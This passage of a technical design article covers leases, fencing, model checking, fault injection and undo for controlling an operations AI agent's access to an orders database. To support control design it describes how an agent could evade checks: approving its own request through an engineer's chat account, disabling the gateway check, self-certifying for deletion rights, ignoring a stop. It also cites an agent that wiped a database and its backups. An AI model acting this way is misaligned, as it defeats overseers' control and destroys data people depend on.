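The smallest groups that can delete the orders are the gateway team alone and the operations agent alone, so the three-party approval doesn't protect the orders. Removing the password stops the agent from deleting them alone, but not the gateway team. If the security team must also sign every gateway update, the smallest groups become the gateway and security teams together, or the original three parties.

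Wu and colleagues break independence into four questions, which can be used to test the gateway. Can the agent change the gateway's rules, for example by editing its settings file? Can it supply everything the gateway requires, perhaps by approving its own request from the engineer's chat account? Can it switch the check off and still delete? Is there any route around the check? A separate test is whether a group that can cause the action can also suppress every contrary record and make its own account the official one. The gateway team would fail that test if it could, on its own, delete orders, erase all records of the deletion and decide which account was official.

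The method misses any route that nobody has listed. Wu and colleagues also applied it to one of their company's products. Ordinary operation of that product needs five trust domains, but replacing a certificate cuts the requirement to three. They don't determine whether the deployed product has other ways around its check.

Independence also matters when an agent earns wider authority through good behavior. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) shows that a condition for promotion can keep dangerous powers from an agent only if there is at least one part of it that the agent can't influence, such as a human signature or an evaluation that the agent can't run on itself. If the operations agent could qualify for deletion rights through test records that it produces, it could in effect grant itself those rights.

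### Four designs compared

The table shows what each mechanism provides by itself. The worked design is the last column with the missing parts added.

| Criterion | Shared chat channel | Lock with a timeout | Lease with fencing | Lease with fencing and a replicated record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One controller | No | Only until a holder outlasts the timeout | Yes | Yes |
| Outside record | Messages survive, but readers must interpret them | Yes, while its server is up | Yes, while its server is up | Yes, even with one of three servers down |
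| Expiry into a safe state | No | Expiry only | Expiry only | Expiry only |
| Epoch check | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Open stop, fresh restart | Anyone can type "stop", and the model may ignore it | No | No | No |
| Work in progress accounted for | No | No | Late database writes only | Late database writes only |
| Bound approvals | No | No | No | No |
| Ready receiver | Sometimes, if people talk it through | No | No | No |
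| Fixed precedence | No | Whoever gets the lock first | New controller over old | New controller over old |
| Independent checker | No | No, the holder checks its own lock | If only the gateway has credentials | If only the gateway has credentials |

The last two columns differ in one row. Replication keeps the record available, which is worth something. If each server is down 1% of the time, a single-server record is unavailable for about seven hours a month. With three servers, at least two must be down at once, which happens for a fraction

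3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

of the time, or about 13 minutes a month, if the servers fail independently. But a company with a single record server should probably build the stop button and the bound approvals before it buys two more servers. They prevent failures that replication doesn't touch.

The chat channel is the weakest design, but it is worth keeping alongside the gateway because it is the only one in which an engineer would naturally explain why the archive job worries them.

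### Checking the rules with a model

A *model checker* is a program that explores every state a small model of a system can reach and looks for one that breaks a stated rule. Such a rule is called an *invariant*. For the orders database, the rules could be:

```
In every reachable state:
    at most one principal has a valid grant for the database
    each command, when accepted, carries the current epoch
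    the gateway accepts nothing from a job with an unlifted stop
    each approval has at most one use
    each request sent outside is listed as done, refused or unknown

Eventually:
    if two record servers, the gateway and a ready principal
    stay connected, that principal can get control
```

The last rule is a liveness property, and the others are safety properties.

Surfing Complexity's *Locks, leases, fencing tokens, FizzBee!* (2025), a programmer's blog post, applies this exercise to two processes that share a resource, with the invariant that they never use it at the same time. With a plain lock the invariant held, but the checker found that a process could crash while holding the lock and block the other forever. Adding an expiry time to the lock fixed this but broke the invariant. Fencing tokens didn't restore it, because if the older token reaches the resource just before the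 newer one, the resource accepts both and the two uses overlap. Kleppmann, whose article made fencing tokens well known, agreed that they don't prevent this.

A reader of the post objected that the resource still carries out the two holders' commands in the right order. That objection holds for a database write that finishes within one transaction, because the writes can't overlap, but not for a mailing that takes several minutes. The criteria therefore cover work in progress separately from the epoch check, and the worked design keeps database statements inside the lease and records outside requests in a list.

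*AgentRFC* (2026), which tests the protocols that agents use to communicate, checks each of its 11 invariants separately, because a checker given all of them at once stops at the first violation. It then replays each violation against the real software to see whether the fault exists there. The people checking the orders database should do both, and should also delete the epoch check from their model and rerun the checker. If it still finds no violation, the model wasn't testing the epoch check.

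If a check of the model finds no faults, that result applies only to the model. A fault that requires four controllers won't appear in a model with three, and the actual gateway may not follow the model's rules.

### Breaking the system on purpose

*Fault injection* means deliberately causing failures in running software. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak advises writing down the expected recovery before causing the fault. For the mailing, the claim might be: "If the gateway dies while sending a batch, no customer gets two copies, and the next controller sees the batch's status within two minutes."

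The most revealing moment to kill a program is between an outside effect and the record of it. Jarmak recommends five kill points, which for the mailing would be:

| Kill the gateway | What should follow |
|---|---|
| Before it sends the batch | The restarted gateway sends it once |
| After sending, before the mail company accepts | It retries under the same idempotency key, and one copy goes out |
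| After acceptance, before the reply arrives | It lists the batch as unknown and asks again under the same key |
| After the reply arrives, before it saves the result | It asks again, because it has lost the reply |
| After it saves the result | It doesn't send the batch again |

If the mail company doesn't support such keys, the gateway shouldn't retry in the middle three cases, and the batch may have to stay "unknown". The testers should also press stop while the gateway is down. If the gateway resumes sending when it restarts, it has failed the test, even if it sends no duplicates.

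The test program must confirm that the kill happened at the intended point, and must not give the restarted gateway information it wouldn't have in real use. Jarmak also runs a naive version that should fail. In one demonstration, a worker died after asking a code host to merge a change but before recording the result. The naive version asked for the merge again and reported success. The guarded version asked once, raised an alert and marked the job as failed. This was more reliable because a person then knew to check.

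Other faults leave two parties with different beliefs without crashing anything. For example, a worker may carry on after losing its lease, or its report of success may arrive after a replacement has redone the work. The testers can produce these faults by delaying messages and showing the scheduling agent an old copy of the authority record. Restarts deserve particular attention because LeaseGuard, the program that protects running tasks, records used permissions only in its process's memory. Zhu and colleagues haven't tested whether a used permission could work again after a restart.

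The log of each test should let an auditor determine, for every action, which rules applied, where the software checked them, what the result was and what happened next. Besanson calls this specification-trace correspondence. One successful recovery isn't enough, because the effect of a failure can change when the failure is repeated, as it did in measurements of three data-processing systems that Jarmak cites. A pass applies only to the configuration tested, so the test should be run again after a change to the timeout or software version.

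### Testing whether a transfer should happen at all

A handover can follow every rule and still give authority to a party that shouldn't have it. Jarmak recommends expanding an agent's authority to act without approval one class of action at a time. Hundreds of clean service restarts are no evidence that the agent can change passwords safely. The agent's record should include proposals that people rejected or let time out, and it should separate proposals approved unchanged from those approved after a correction. Otherwise, if an engineer approves every deletion but only after fixing the date range, the agent will have a 100% approval rate even though it can't be trusted with dates.

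An agent that completes 100 independent handovers without a serious error could still have a true error rate of about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If an error is rare and disastrous, a company may never collect enough cases to establish how often it happens, and Jarmak would keep human approval permanently.

The company also needs to test its engineers. It can ask them which resources an action will affect and how to reverse it before showing them the answer. It should test stop and override powers with the engineer's own login, not an administrator's. It should also remove each of the gate's dependencies in an isolated copy of the system, because one of Jarmak's own gates stopped blocking anything when a program it needed was missing.

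### What the design costs

On the night in the timeline, no deletion could start for more than three and a half minutes. This delay was harmless for an archive job, but if a disk had been about to fill up, it could have taken the store offline. Shorter leases would reduce the wait but make false alarms more common, and they would not shorten the time an engineer needed to wake up and read, which was most of the delay.

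The gateway is also a single point of failure. If it fails, work stops until a spare safely replaces it. Checking the record before every action would add a small delay, so the gateway keeps a copy of the current grant. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) compares such copies to those in processor memory and works out how outdated one can become under four methods of revocation. In the worked design, a gateway cut off from the record could accept commands from a revoked controller for up to a minute.

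The largest burden probably falls on people. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) reports that AITH, a protocol for delegating authority to agents, let 79.5% of actions run without a person, sent 6.1% to one and blocked 14.4%. At those rates, an agent that attempts 500 actions in an eight-hour night would interrupt the engineer about 30 times, or once every 16 minutes, and would have 72 actions refused. Nobody reads carefully at that pace for long, so it helps to ask for fewer, larger decisions, such as one approval for a whole reviewed plan.

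### When undo is enough

Much of this is unnecessary for actions that someone can reverse cheaply. Let *p* be the chance that an action turns out to conflict with someone else's, U the cost of undoing it, and D the cost of checking it beforehand. Undo is the better choice when

p × U < D

If one change in a thousand to the backup schedule causes a conflict, and an engineer needs five minutes to fix it, fixes take an average of 0.3 seconds per change. That is far less time than approving each change would take. For order logs under a legal hold, U has no sensible upper limit.

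*POLAR* (2026) describes two existing systems for undoing agents' work. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step of a plan and runs them in reverse order if the plan fails. STRATUS keeps a stack of completed actions that a dedicated undo agent can reverse. POLAR itself scores proposed actions by how reversible they are, so a gateway can block those that score too low.

"Reversible" needs a precise definition before anyone relies on it. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) has each tool declare what reverses an action, who has the authority to reverse it, what that costs and how long it remains possible. If one step can't be reversed, the job as a whole can't be fully reversed. *NaSh* (2025), a design for a command shell run by a language model, applies the earliest time limit to all linked calls. If a deleted server can be recovered for seven days but the related payment can be canceled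 for only 30 minutes, the whole job is reversible for 30 minutes.

The agent must also have no access to the means of reversal. Jarmak recounts a practitioner's report from spring 2026 of an agent that deleted a production database in nine seconds. The same credentials gave access to the backups, which the company couldn't recover.

An undo can cause a conflict. Suppose the operations agent raises the database's connection limit from 200 to 500, and the engineer then raises it to 600. If the agent undoes its own change by restoring 200, it also overwrites the engineer's change. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that when agents' actions interleave, reversing one agent's work may require coordination with the others. An undo therefore needs a current epoch and a version check, like any other command.

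A sensible compromise is to sort actions by how reversible they are. That architecture classes them as fully, partly or not reversible, and requires explicit authorization for the last group. The company could let the agent change backup times with only a version check and a log, and reserve the full design for deletions, payments and emails. It could also make some actions easier to reverse, for example by moving old logs to separate storage for a week instead of deleting them. The logs would have to go to a different disk to free space on the one that is full at 02:14.
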